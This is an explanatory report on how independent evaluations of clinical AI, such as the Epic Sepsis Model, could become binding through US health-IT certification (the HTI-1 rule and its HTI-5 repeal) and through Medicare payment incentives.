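# Making independent verdicts on clinical AI binding: US health-IT certification and EU conformity assessment

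## What an independent verdict on a clinical AI system is, and what would make it binding

Clinical AI is software that learns from data and informs or makes decisions about patients' care. One example is the hospital sepsis alert. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot recognize sepsis while it is still developing. Many hospitals therefore run software that checks each patient's electronic record every few minutes, calculates a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score reaches a set cut-off.

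A clinical AI system involves four parties. The developer makes it, and the deployer, usually a hospital or clinic, uses it on patients. An evaluator, independent of both, tests it. The regulator is the public authority that writes or enforces the rules for the other three. The evaluator compares measurements with a set standard to reach a verdict, which is a pass or fail judgment on a stated system for a stated use. A verdict does not by itself oblige anyone to act. Unless a law attaches a consequence to it, a hospital can read a failing verdict and keep using the system.

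### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic record software to hospitals, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported in its documentation that the model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who does not. It is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking.

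In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan, Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh among them, published a test of the model on their own health system's patients. They took 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and compared the model's scores with a definition of sepsis that drew on federal surveillance criteria and diagnosis codes. The AUROC came out at 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With the cut-off at a score of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Subtraction gives the rest:

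| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 cases, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases caught, was 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 8.3 for every case it caught, so an alert was right about 12% of the time. Picking stays at random would have been right 6.6% of the time. In all but 183 of the 843 cases, the patient had received antibiotics promptly, so the clinicians had not needed the help. The model therefore flagged 38 stays for each patient whose treatment it might have sped up.

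In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by the clinician's intervention, such as an order for antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. The Michigan team excluded scores from after the clinician had intervened. The two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and Singh did not accuse Epic of an error in its analysis.

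Epic disputed the conclusions, Healthcare Innovation reported. The company said that Michigan had chosen a low cut-off, which would be expected to produce more false alarms, and that a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina had linked the system to lower mortality. The cut-off argument is weaker than it looks, because AUROC does not depend on the cut-off and a higher one would have caught fewer than 33% of the cases. The mortality evidence is a different kind of measurement and deserves more attention, but there is little of it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) know of only one study that suggests the model improved outcomes, a before-and-after comparison that they consider open to serious bias.

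Later tests of the first version mostly matched Michigan's results. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies covering 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. In 2022 Epic released a replacement that each health system can retrain on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed this second version through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. False alarms remained common. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct.

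In August 2025, four years after the Michigan result, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version and 95 were using the second, according to Epic.

### Measurement, threshold and verdict

A measurement is a number obtained by a stated method, such as the AUROC of 0.63. A threshold is the value that number has to reach, and is separate from the software's cut-off for triggering an alert. A verdict is the result of comparing the measurement with the threshold. The Michigan study was not quite a verdict in this sense, because it had no threshold. It concluded that the model predicted sepsis poorly by comparing it with Epic's claims and ordinary clinical practice.

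Whether the same figures pass or fail depends on the pass mark. The model's 0.63 passes if the standard is ranking patients better than chance, but fails if it is 0.76, the bottom of Epic's own range. A hospital willing to look at ten patients for every true case would accept the model's figure of 8.3, but one with fewer nurses, willing to look at only five, would not.

A model's measured performance also depends on how the condition it predicts is defined. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, and scored the same predictions against three common definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85 under the definition for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the one researchers favour and 0.94 under the one for hospital quality reporting. If the minimum AUROC had been 0.90, the model would have passed only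 under the quality-reporting definition. Yet a smaller share of its alerts were correct under that definition (6.8%) than under the research definition (11.4%).

Which patients are counted matters just as much. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable for them. At Michigan, that removed 30% of sepsis cases. Counting those patients as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. The choice of time window can have an even larger effect. In the 2021 study, clinicians would have had to examine 8 patients per sepsis case if they responded only to the first alert in a stay, but 109 if they re-examined patients at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours.

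A usable standard has to specify much more than a numerical threshold, and current rules rarely specify even that. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) compares several of them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. The voluntary risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, calls for documented test sets and metrics. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, ties the evidence to the context of use. None of them specifies which metric to use or what value is good enough. El Filali and Bedar think this is deliberate, because evaluation methods change quickly and depend on how a system is built, so a threshold written into law would soon be out of date.

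The sepsis results give that view some support. To catch 60% of cases, the second version needed a cut-off of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so no single national setting would have suited both. But if no rule specifies the standard, a developer can answer any failing result by saying that the evaluator used the wrong one, as Epic partly did in its reply to Michigan.

### A proposed numerical gate

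Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) try to fill the gap with *RISED* (reliability, inclusivity, sensitivity, equity and deployability), a set of tests for a system that is not yet in use.

For reliability, the tester re-encodes patient records without changing their clinical meaning, for instance by switching units, and counts how many yes-or-no results flip. On average, fewer than 5% may do so. For inclusivity, the AUROC may differ by at most 0.05 between the best-served and worst-served demographic groups. For sensitivity, which has an unusual meaning in this scheme, the tester moves the cut-off across a wide range, and no more than 10% of patients may switch from one side of it to the other. Deployability covers computing speed and the consistency of the model's explanations. The equity test compares scores with a separate measure of clinical need; it can reveal a problem but has no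 pass mark.

Each main result has a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that the test data leave plausible. The system passes a test if the whole interval is on the right side of the threshold and fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. For example, 9.8% of patients changed sides in a test of a diabetes model built on a US health survey. The limit was 10%, but the interval ran from 7.8% to 11.6%, so the result was inconclusive.

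The clear decision rule is the most useful part of the proposal. The thresholds are less firm, since Bellibatlu and colleagues describe them as starting values that users can and should adjust. In their own check, a model tested on synthetic patients fails reliability at the default limit of 5% but passes at 7.5%. Adjustable thresholds suit a research tool, but in a legal standard they would let the party being tested change its own passing threshold.

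The researchers trained their models themselves, on public or synthetic data, so none of their verdicts concerns a product in hospital use. None of the eight tests that count towards a pass sets a minimum AUROC or a minimum share of cases caught, so the first Epic model would not have failed solely because of its AUROC of 0.63.

Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot itself mandate enforcement, and that a failing result blocks a system only if the deployer chooses to treat it as binding. They name two "plausible attachment points", places in existing rules where the law could give an outside verdict some effect: the US decision-support rule known as HTI-1 and the EU's conformity assessment.

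### Four conditions for a binding verdict

Better tests would not have changed what hospitals were required to do about the Epic model. A verdict is binding only if four conditions are met at the same time.

1. The law recognises the evaluator. Some rule says whose verdict counts, and what independence and competence that body must have. Otherwise a developer can set a favourable test of its own beside an unfavourable one from outside.
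2. The standard is fixed. Before the test, a rule settles the measurement, the patients, the definition of the disease and the threshold. It also settles what an inconclusive result means: whether the system stays out until somebody shows that it is good enough, or stays in until somebody shows that it is not.
3. A named party has a duty. The developer must correct or withdraw the system, or the deployer must stop using it, or the regulator must open a case.
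4. A consequence follows if that party does nothing, such as a fine, a lost certificate or a ban on sale.

The periodic roadworthiness test that many countries require for cars meets all four conditions, and it would be only advisory if any one were missing. The state authorises the garage, a published manual gives the limits for brakes and tyres, the owner must present the car, and driving it after a serious failure is an offence.

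The Michigan study met none of these conditions. The researchers had no legal standing as evaluators, and because they worked for a health system that used the model, they were independent of the developer but not of the deployer. No rule specified which definition of sepsis to use or what AUROC was high enough. Neither Epic nor any hospital had to respond to the paper, and hospitals that kept the old version faced no penalty. Epic's revision is hard to credit to the study, since the company told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work on the new model in February 2021, months before the paper came out. Singh concluded that clinical software needs more regulatory oversight.

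Product certification is an established way to combine the four conditions. An authorised body checks a product against published requirements and issues or refuses a certificate, which the law or buyers require. Two such procedures already apply to clinical software. In the United States, bodies authorised by ONC, the health department's office for health IT, certify the record software through which tools like the sepsis alert reach clinicians. HTI-1 added disclosure duties for predictive tools to that programme in 2024, and those duties end on 28 December 2026. In the European Union, the developer of a medical AI system must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the product meets the legal requirements, before selling it. If an outside verdict counted in either procedure, it could stop a system before it reached a patient, without a new inspectorate. The verdict would still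 need a threshold, and neither HTI-1 nor the AI Act sets a score that a sepsis alert has to reach.

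## The US decision-support rule, and where an outside evaluation could enter it

In the United States, health-record software is certified against ONC's criteria, each of which describes something the software must be able to do, such as recording allergies or sending a summary to another hospital. The programme is voluntary, though Medicare's payment rules give hospitals a strong reason to buy certified products. The criterion for decision support, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), comes from ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), the rule known as HTI-1. According to a timeline from ONC (2023), it replaced an older criterion on 1 January 2025 in the definition of a Base EHR, the minimum set of functions for a certified record system. Developers had to certify to the new criterion for their products to keep meeting that definition.

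ONC's *Decision support interventions*, a guide for developers and certification bodies, prints the criterion's six paragraphs in full. Under paragraphs (i) to (iii), certified software must present decision-support tools while the user is working in it, and let chosen staff configure the tools by role and switch them on. Paragraph (iv) lists the source attributes, the facts about each tool that the software must be able to show. Paragraph (v) covers who can read and edit those facts, and paragraph (vi) covers how the developer manages risk. Paragraphs (iv) to (vi) are still in force in early December 2026, but a later rule, HTI-5, deletes them from 28 December 2026.

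### Which tools the duties covered

HTI-1 created a category called predictive decision support. The definition, which National Law Review quotes, covers any technology that helps people make decisions using a model that has learned relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis.

Whether a tool counts as predictive depends mostly on where its rule came from. Suppose a hospital alerts a nurse whenever a patient's temperature is above 38°C and heart rate is above 90, because a guideline committee chose those limits. The alert is not predictive, because nobody derived the rule from training data. It belongs to the criterion's other category, evidence-based decision support, for which the software had to show 13 simpler facts, such as the guideline's citation and whether the rule uses the patient's race. The Epic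 Sepsis Model is predictive, because Epic fitted it to the records of past patients. The definition covers models of any complexity, from a regression on ten variables to a language model, and sets no minimum level of danger to the patient.

The full set of duties applied to a predictive tool only if it was "supplied by the health IT developer as part of its Health IT Module" (the certified product). ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that either the certified developer or another party may have made the supplied tool. If Epic included another company's sepsis model in its certified record system, Epic had to provide the source attributes for that model too.

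If a hospital bought the same model directly from its maker, or built one itself, the record software had to provide fields for the attributes, but nobody had to fill them in. The same sepsis model could therefore arrive with 31 completed fields or with none, depending on who sold it. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-IT association, counts health systems, outside developers and medical publishers among the third parties whose tools were treated this way. ONC had proposed requiring the software to flag missing information about these tools, but later dropped the idea, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*.

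### The 31 source attributes

The regulation sorts the 31 attributes for predictive tools into nine groups. For 11 of the attributes, the software could display a notice that the information was unavailable.

| Group | Attributes | What they describe | May be "not available" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer's name and contact, funding source, what the output is, type of output | 0 |
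| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | 0 |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid; known risks and limitations | 0 |
| Development | 4 | Who was in the training data, which demographic variables the model uses, how representative the data are, how relevant they are to the place of use | 0 |
| Fairness process | 2 | How the developer sought fair output and reduced bias | 0 |
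| External validation | 4 | Data source or setting, party that did the testing, demographics, process | 4 |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in test data from the training source; validity and fairness in other data; studies of patient outcomes | 3 |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How the developer or hospital monitors validity and fairness; validity and fairness in local data | 2 |
| Updates | 2 | How and how often the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects performance problems | 2 |
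| Total | 31 | | 11 |

The descriptions had to be in plain language, complete and up to date. The software had to make them available to "a limited set of identified users", which in practice meant the people the hospital chose. It did not have to show them to every nurse who received an alert.

Paragraph (v) also required the software to let those same chosen users record and change any of the listed attributes and add new ones. This was the only point at which an outside verdict could enter the system without a change in the law. Users at a hospital who had read the Michigan study could have added a 32nd field called "independent verdict" and entered "fail". But no other customer would have seen the entry, Epic would not have had to respond to it, and the next administrator with editing rights could have deleted it.

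### External validation and the words "not available"

Four of the attributes come close to describing an independent test: who tested the tool on data other than those used to develop it, where, on which patients, and how. Five more cover the results: validity and fairness in external data, validity and fairness in the hospital's own data, and any studies of whether patients did better. An evaluator's findings could appear in any of these nine fields, but the developer could mark all nine "not available". The other two optional fields concern updates.

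The 20 required fields include only two measures of performance, and both come from test data from the same source as the training data. A model nearly always does best on such data, because the patients, coding habits and laboratory equipment match what it learned from. So readers were guaranteed the most favorable figures but might not get results from other data.

In this regulation, "external" describes the data, not the tester. A developer could test its own model at a new hospital and enter its own name under "party that conducted the external testing", and that answer would be honest and complete. ONC did not require the tester to be independent of the developer or to have any particular competence.

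"Validity" has no fixed measure either. A developer could report AUROC, sensitivity or something else, for whichever definition of the disease it preferred. These choices could change the reported result a lot, as the second Epic model's score did when Dutta and colleagues changed the definition of sepsis.

Allowing blanks was defensible, because a new tool has no external results and a small developer may have no partner hospital to provide them. If ONC had required a figure, it might have kept useful tools out of certified software until somebody paid for a study. A careful buyer can also learn something from an explicit "not available". But allowing blanks meant that a developer could comply in full even if no outsider had ever examined the tool.

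### The sepsis alert on a model card

People in the industry call a completed set of source attributes a model card. Hospitals were still using the first Epic Sepsis Model seven months after the duties began, so a card for it is a realistic example. The table is an illustration that puts Epic's and Michigan's published figures in the relevant fields, and it does not reproduce Epic's own card. The last column shows the same fields for a tool that only its developer has tested.

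| Field | Card with the Michigan result | Card with no outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Validity in data from the training source | AUROC 0.76 to 0.83 | AUROC 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Setting of the external validation | 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, December 2018 to October 2019 | Not available |
| Party that conducted the testing | University of Michigan researchers | Not available |
| Validation process | Scores from before clinicians acted, checked against surveillance criteria and diagnosis codes | Not available |
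| Validity in external data | AUROC 0.63; at a cut-off of 6, 33% of cases caught and 12% of alerts correct | Not available |
| Studies of outcomes | Prisma Health: lower mortality | Not available |
| Validity in local data | The hospital's own figure, if it has one | Not available |

(The first row assumes that Epic's range came from the same source as its training data. If it came from other hospitals, it belongs under external data, next to Michigan's 0.63.)

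The middle column would have been useful to a purchasing committee because it lists 0.63 a few lines below 0.83, and anyone who knows what the numbers mean would ask about the gap. But the card has no field for "fail" and no pass mark from which a reader could infer a failure. A hospital could read the whole card and leave the alert running, and neither the hospital nor Epic would have broken any rule.

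The duty to keep descriptions complete and up to date suggests that a developer could not have used the last column when a damaging study existed, and a company would have had trouble defending "not available" for a result published in a major medical journal. But the regulation does not require developers to search for outside studies, and it does not specify which one to describe when there are several. A developer with one good external result and one bad one could plausibly have filled the fields with the good one.

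### What the certificate covered

The certificate applied to the record software. A certification body checking a product against this criterion looked at whether the attributes were present, whether chosen staff could open and edit them, and whether the developer had applied its risk practices. It did not examine the accuracy of the sepsis model, so a product could pass whether its alert had an AUROC of 0.50, 0.63 or 0.95. The accompanying requirements covered matters such as privacy, accessibility, quality management and design for safe use, and none of them set a level of clinical performance.

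Paragraph (vi) came closest to regulating the tool itself. For every predictive tool it supplied, the developer had to analyse risks to eight characteristics: validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. It also had to take steps against the risks it found and have policies for how it acquired, managed and used data. Section 170.402(b)(4) separately required it to review and update both the risk practices and the source attributes. ONC also required a public summary of the risk practices.

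A failing outside result bears directly on validity, so a developer that ignored the Michigan study would have had difficulty explaining its risk analysis. But the regulation requires analysis and mitigation without setting a limit on acceptable risk. A developer could therefore have written that it had considered the study, thought the definition of sepsis unsuitable, and advised customers to raise the cut-off. Epic had already made the point about the cut-off in public.

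Anyone could read the public summary, but it described practices, such as who reviews a model and how often. The performance figures were in the source attributes, which required a hospital's login. An evaluator who was not a customer could not compare what developers had told different hospitals, and could not easily find out which tools lacked an external test.

### How ONC could have made a verdict count

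Bellibatlu and colleagues identified HTI-1 as a place where an outside verdict could gain legal effect. The rule ONC adopted gave outside verdicts no legal effect, but it came close enough that we can identify the words that would have had to change.

The smallest amendment would have changed two clauses. ONC could have removed external validation from the list of fields that may be "not available", and replaced "party that conducted the external testing" with a body that is independent of the developer and deployer and appears on a list ONC keeps. Every predictive tool in certified software would then have needed an independent test, though a tool that failed could still have been sold with the failure recorded on its card. The amendment would have defined who counts as an evaluator and required the developer to find one, but the hospital could still have ignored the result.

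To turn the result into a verdict, ONC would also have needed a standard. The criterion already refers to a separate document, the United States Core Data for Interoperability, for the items of patient data that software must handle, and ONC moved developers from version 1 of that document to version 3 with a deadline at the end of 2025. A test standard for sepsis alerts could have worked the same way, with its own definition of sepsis, rules on which patients to count, a time window and minimum values. ONC could then have updated the standard without changing the criterion, which would have gone some way to meet El Filali and Bedar's worry that a threshold in law soon goes out of date. This would have taken considerable work, because sepsis, readmission, falls and kidney failure each need their own standard, and somebody would have had to win agreement on all of them.

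Under the last amendment, paragraph (vi) could have barred developers from supplying a predictive tool whose latest verdict was a fail, and the existing review duty could have required a new test after every major update. A failing tool left in the product would then have been a defect in the certified software, and the certification body could have acted on it.

None of this would have reached a model that the hospital bought elsewhere or built itself. It might even have increased the number of such models, because developers would have had a good reason to sell a tool separately if only tools supplied inside certified software needed an independent examination. ONC could not have closed this gap alone, and it acknowledged in its later proposal to repeal the duties that limits on its authority prevented it from treating similar technologies alike. It is also uncertain whether a statute that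 provides for voluntary certification of health IT would support clinical pass marks at all.

### The repeal

ONC instead proposed, on 29 December 2025, to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revise seven, including the one for decision support. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. According to its summary, the rule is meant to reduce burden, offer developers and providers flexibility, and support innovation. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from its audit office, confirms that the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027.

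The final version is milder than the proposal. It removes 14 criteria and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reported. On predictive tools, however, ONC did not retreat. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists the deletions:

- paragraph (iv), the source attributes;
- paragraph (v), access to the attributes and the ability to edit them;
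- paragraph (vi), the management of risk;
- section 170.402(b)(4), the duty to keep reviewing the risk practices and attributes.

The 13 attributes for evidence-based tools go too, since they are in paragraph (iv).

The core of paragraphs (i) to (iii) remains. Certified software must still present decision support while the user is working, let chosen staff configure it by role, and let them activate both evidence-based and predictive tools. It must also collect users' feedback on evidence-based tools and export it with the action taken, the user, the date and the place. That feedback clause has never covered predictive tools, so it does not require the software to record what a nurse did after a predictive tool's sepsis alert. ONC's proposal also had some narrower edits to these paragraphs, one of which would cut the types of data that predictive tools must be able to draw on, after developers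 complained about having to support items such as the type of a patient's phone number.

From 28 December, the criterion will require certified software to let a hospital switch on a predictive tool, without requiring anyone to tell the hospital how well the tool works. Developers may keep their model cards, and hospitals may ask for them in contracts.

### The dispute over who read the cards

The argument about the repeal was largely about whether anyone used the source attributes. In the proposal, ONC wrote that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one since the start of 2025. It also had no such evidence that the duties had led a hospital to drop a deficient algorithm or to test one on its own patients. ONC concluded that it had been wrong to assume that hospitals choosing a tool would find this information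 valuable.

That absence is weak support for so strong a conclusion. The cards had been in use for less than a year when ONC published the proposal, and hospital staff open them inside private software, where the public cannot see who reads them. ONC cited no counts of card views, though the developers it certifies could have supplied some. For its claim that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards, it relied on a letter from the developers' trade association, the EHR Association. The association later said it was pleased that the final rule adopted a number of its recommendations (EHR Association, 2026). The claim about clinicians is plausible, and developers do know how their customers behave, but it came from the companies that had to fill in the cards.

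*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), Nonalgorithmic's essay on the repeal, reports that a large majority of comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters argued that ONC was looking at the wrong readers, and that the real ones are a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, who decide whether a tool goes live and later check it against what the developer promised. The regulation's wording supports this view, because it required access for a limited set of identified users, which describes a purchasing committee better than a ward full of nurses. A committee may also read a card once, before buying, and never open it again, so a low number of views would not show that the card was useless.

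The reply only partly answers ONC's point, because ONC's sentence also covered administrators. Opponents needed evidence that administrators had used the cards, but they mostly offered evidence that hospitals wanted information. The California Department of Justice (2026) drew on an inquiry into hospital algorithms that the state's attorney general had opened in August 2022. Many hospitals had told the state that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally had little insight into how vendors built their models, and vendors often claimed trade secrecy when hospitals sought it. Because the inquiry began more than two years before the cards became compulsory, it provides good evidence of the problem that HTI-1 was meant to solve but little evidence about whether the cards solved it.

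California also cited the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. In March 2025 the coalition collected more than 150 responses from its members, and about 90% rated transparency in AI as important. But the respondents had already joined a group devoted to the subject, and they could call transparency important without committing to anything. The coalition's deployment of model cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, is more persuasive, because health systems do not usually take on extra documents that nobody intends to read. Deployment still does not show that the cards changed any decisions.

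So both sides argued about usage without measuring it. Two fairly cheap studies would have helped. One would have sampled cards from the main developers to see how many of the 11 optional fields contained anything. The other would have counted the hospitals whose committees had opened a card before approving a tool. The first matters particularly for outside verdicts because, if most external validation fields read "not available", committees had little reason to look, and low use would have resulted from the exemption. California argued similarly that cards providers found hard to use should be revised, and that poor or misleading entries would themselves make a card useless.

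### Benefits, cost and uneven treatment

When ONC adopted HTI-1, it estimated that better information would lead hospitals to choose more accurate models. Sepsis was one of its two worked examples, and it expected more sensitive sepsis models alone to save as much as $3 billion over ten years. In the repeal proposal, ONC said it had found no evidence that the cards led hospitals to evaluate AI better, and that it understood the expected benefits were not occurring. One year is a short test of a ten-year forecast, but the Epic case gives ONC some support. The Michigan result was public for four years, in far more detail than any card would have given, and many hospitals still kept the first version. If a well-known study did not persuade them to drop it, a few lines in a settings menu probably would not have either. This is a reason to doubt disclosure as a remedy, but the government could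 respond either by removing the disclosure or by attaching a duty to it.

The department estimates net savings of $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year from 2027. This figure covers the whole of HTI-5, including the 14 deleted criteria that have nothing to do with AI, so it cannot be compared with the value of model cards alone. According to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter that favours the repeal, ONC said it had seen no benefits to justify the cost and that the duties fell on a relatively limited group of developers.

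ONC's best argument is that HTI-1 bound only companies that sold certified record systems, and not the many others that sold AI tools to the same hospitals. A certified developer had to document its sepsis model while a rival without a certificate did not, even though the rival's model was no safer for patients. Extending the duty to every developer would have restored fairness between competitors, but ONC did not have the power to do that. It could treat them equally only by removing the duty from certified developers.

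According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC also said that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. But many of the tools in record software fall outside the FDA's review, so this division of labour leaves a gap for those tools. The proposal also relied on a January 2025 executive order about removing barriers to American leadership in AI. California replied that an executive order does not by itself justify a change in regulation, and that the agency must still give adequate reasons.

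This repeal is in tension with ONC's decision to abandon its plan to delete all 13 privacy and security criteria after most commenters objected. According to Gayed, they worried that without a federal requirement, each hospital would have to verify the features for itself, and that small and rural hospitals lack the bargaining power to get them into a contract. Gayed thinks ONC was right to keep security requirements federal, because buyers cannot easily check security, and to leave explanations of AI to the market. But the reasoning for keeping the privacy criteria applies at least as well to external validation, because buyers cannot easily check a sepsis model either. The Michigan team needed tens of thousands of patient records and a defensible definition of sepsis to do it, and a rural hospital lacks the patients and statisticians.

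An outside verdict could now realistically enter certification only through paragraph (iii), the part of the criterion that provides for switching predictive tools on. ONC could amend it so that certified software may offer only tools with a current pass from a recognised evaluator. ONC would have to specify the evaluator, the standard and the reporting fields from scratch. Its last attempt was slow even without a pass mark. ONC proposed the source attributes in April 2023, and developers did not have to provide them until January 2025.

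## How US certification reaches hospitals, and what happens when it is lost

Developers seek certification because hospitals want certified products. Hospitals want them largely because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, pays a hospital less for inpatient care if it cannot show that it uses certified record software. Certification is voluntary, so its influence on hospitals depends on that loss of income.

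### From a certificate to a Medicare payment

A developer can certify a product to a handful of ONC's criteria or to dozens. The minimum set, the Base EHR, has traditionally covered patients' demographic and clinical information, decision support, doctors' orders, quality-of-care data, and exchange with other systems, according to Ouellette's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*.

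Medicare has its own definition of certified technology, in 42 CFR 495.4. It starts from ONC's Base EHR definition and adds the criteria that a hospital needs for its reports to Medicare. A hospital may meet the definition by combining products from several developers. ONC controls most of what the definition contains, and CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, usually follows ONC's changes. In July 2026, CMS changed its list of required criteria to match ONC's HTI-5 proposal, three months before ONC published the final version (*FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System*, 2026).

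The payment depends on the Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program. A hospital uses certified technology for a period of at least 180 days that it chooses, and reports on measures such as electronic prescribing and the exchange of records. If the report is satisfactory, the hospital counts as a "meaningful user" for that year; otherwise, Medicare cuts its rates in a later year. The program is separate from Medicare's conditions of participation, which a hospital has to meet to be paid at all.

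According to Ouellette, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified health IT. From 2011 the government paid hospitals and doctors bonuses for adopting certified records, and it began cutting hospitals' rates only in the 2015 fiscal year, so the payment cut can't explain all of that adoption. But now that the bonuses have ended, the cut is the main federal incentive for hospitals to keep using certified software.

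### What one hospital would lose

Medicare raises its inpatient rates each October. For the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026, hospital costs were forecast to rise by 3.2%, and CMS subtracted 0.9 percentage points for productivity, leaving an increase of 2.3%. A hospital that is not a meaningful user loses three-quarters of the 3.2%, or 2.4 points, so its rates fall by 0.1%. The *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) from HFMA, an association of hospital finance staff, confirms this figure.

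The loss in dollars depends on how many Medicare patients a hospital treats and how ill they are. Medicare multiplies a national base rate by a weight for each patient's diagnosis, so a stay with a weight of 2 earns twice the base rate. IHA's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026), a summary for hospitals in Illinois, puts the new base rate for operating costs at $6,848.98. Suppose a mid-sized hospital has 5,000 Medicare stays a year with an average weight of 1.6, local wages at the national average, and no special payments.

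| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Weighted stays (5,000 × 1.6) | 8,000 |
| Payment at the full rate (8,000 × $6,848.98) | $54.79 million |
| Base rate after the cut ($6,848.98 × 0.999 ÷ 1.023) | $6,688.30 |
| Loss per weighted stay | $160.68 |
| Loss for the year | $1.29 million |

The hospital loses about 2.3% of its operating payments from traditional Medicare. It could lose more, because Medicare's separate quality-reporting programme also requires some reports to come from certified software. A hospital that fails both programmes loses the full 3.2 points, or $1.71 million in this example.

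A $1.29 million cut is large enough to matter to a hospital, but replacing its record system usually costs far more. The cut also doesn't directly affect what private Medicare Advantage plans pay, and these plans now cover more than half of Medicare's beneficiaries. Each year's cut applies to that year only, so a hospital that returns to certified software gets its full rate back. The penalty is a good reason to choose a certified product when buying a new system, but a weaker reason to abandon one that is already running.

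### Testing, certification and checks in use

Two kinds of private organisation, both authorised by ONC, carry out testing and certification. A testing laboratory runs the product through ONC's test method for each criterion. A certification body reviews the results and issues the certificate. Every week it sends ONC an updated list of certified products, which ONC publishes as the Certified Health IT Product List. Developers pay for testing, certification and later checks, so the organisations that judge a product depend on its maker for fees. ONC's power to withdraw their authorisation is the main safeguard against leniency.

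Certification bodies must also check that products still work as certified once customers are using them, which ONC calls surveillance. A check can start from a complaint, a developer's own report, a problem that a laboratory notices or a referral from another agency. According to ASTP/ONC's *Certification Program Enforcement and Oversight* (2025), complaints may come from "providers, patients, or others that may interact with the product". An evaluator who had tested a sepsis alert at a hospital could therefore submit the result. The certification body would then check whether the software still met the certification criteria, none of which covers the alert's accuracy.

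When the body finds a fault, which the programme calls a non-conformity, the developer must propose a corrective action plan and carry it out. The body must begin suspending the certificate if the developer submits no plan, refuses to revise it or misses its deadlines. The same applies if the developer stops paying fees, fails to report changes to the product or denies access for a check. If the developer still does nothing, the body can withdraw the certificate.

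### Direct review by ONC

Until 2016 ONC relied on the certification bodies to do all this. ONC (2016) then gave itself the power of direct review, under which it can investigate a certified product or its developer without waiting for a certification body. It can open a review in three situations:

- it reasonably believes that the product may present a serious risk to public health or safety;
- the case would be difficult in practice for a certification body to handle;
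- it reasonably believes that the developer has broken one of the continuing conditions of certification.

The safety ground looks promising for an outside verdict. A sepsis alert that misses two-thirds of cases might well present a serious risk, especially if nurses have come to rely on it. ONC judges whether a risk is serious by its nature, extent and severity, how soon harm might occur, and what anyone is doing to reduce it. The Michigan figures would help ONC assess the extent and severity.

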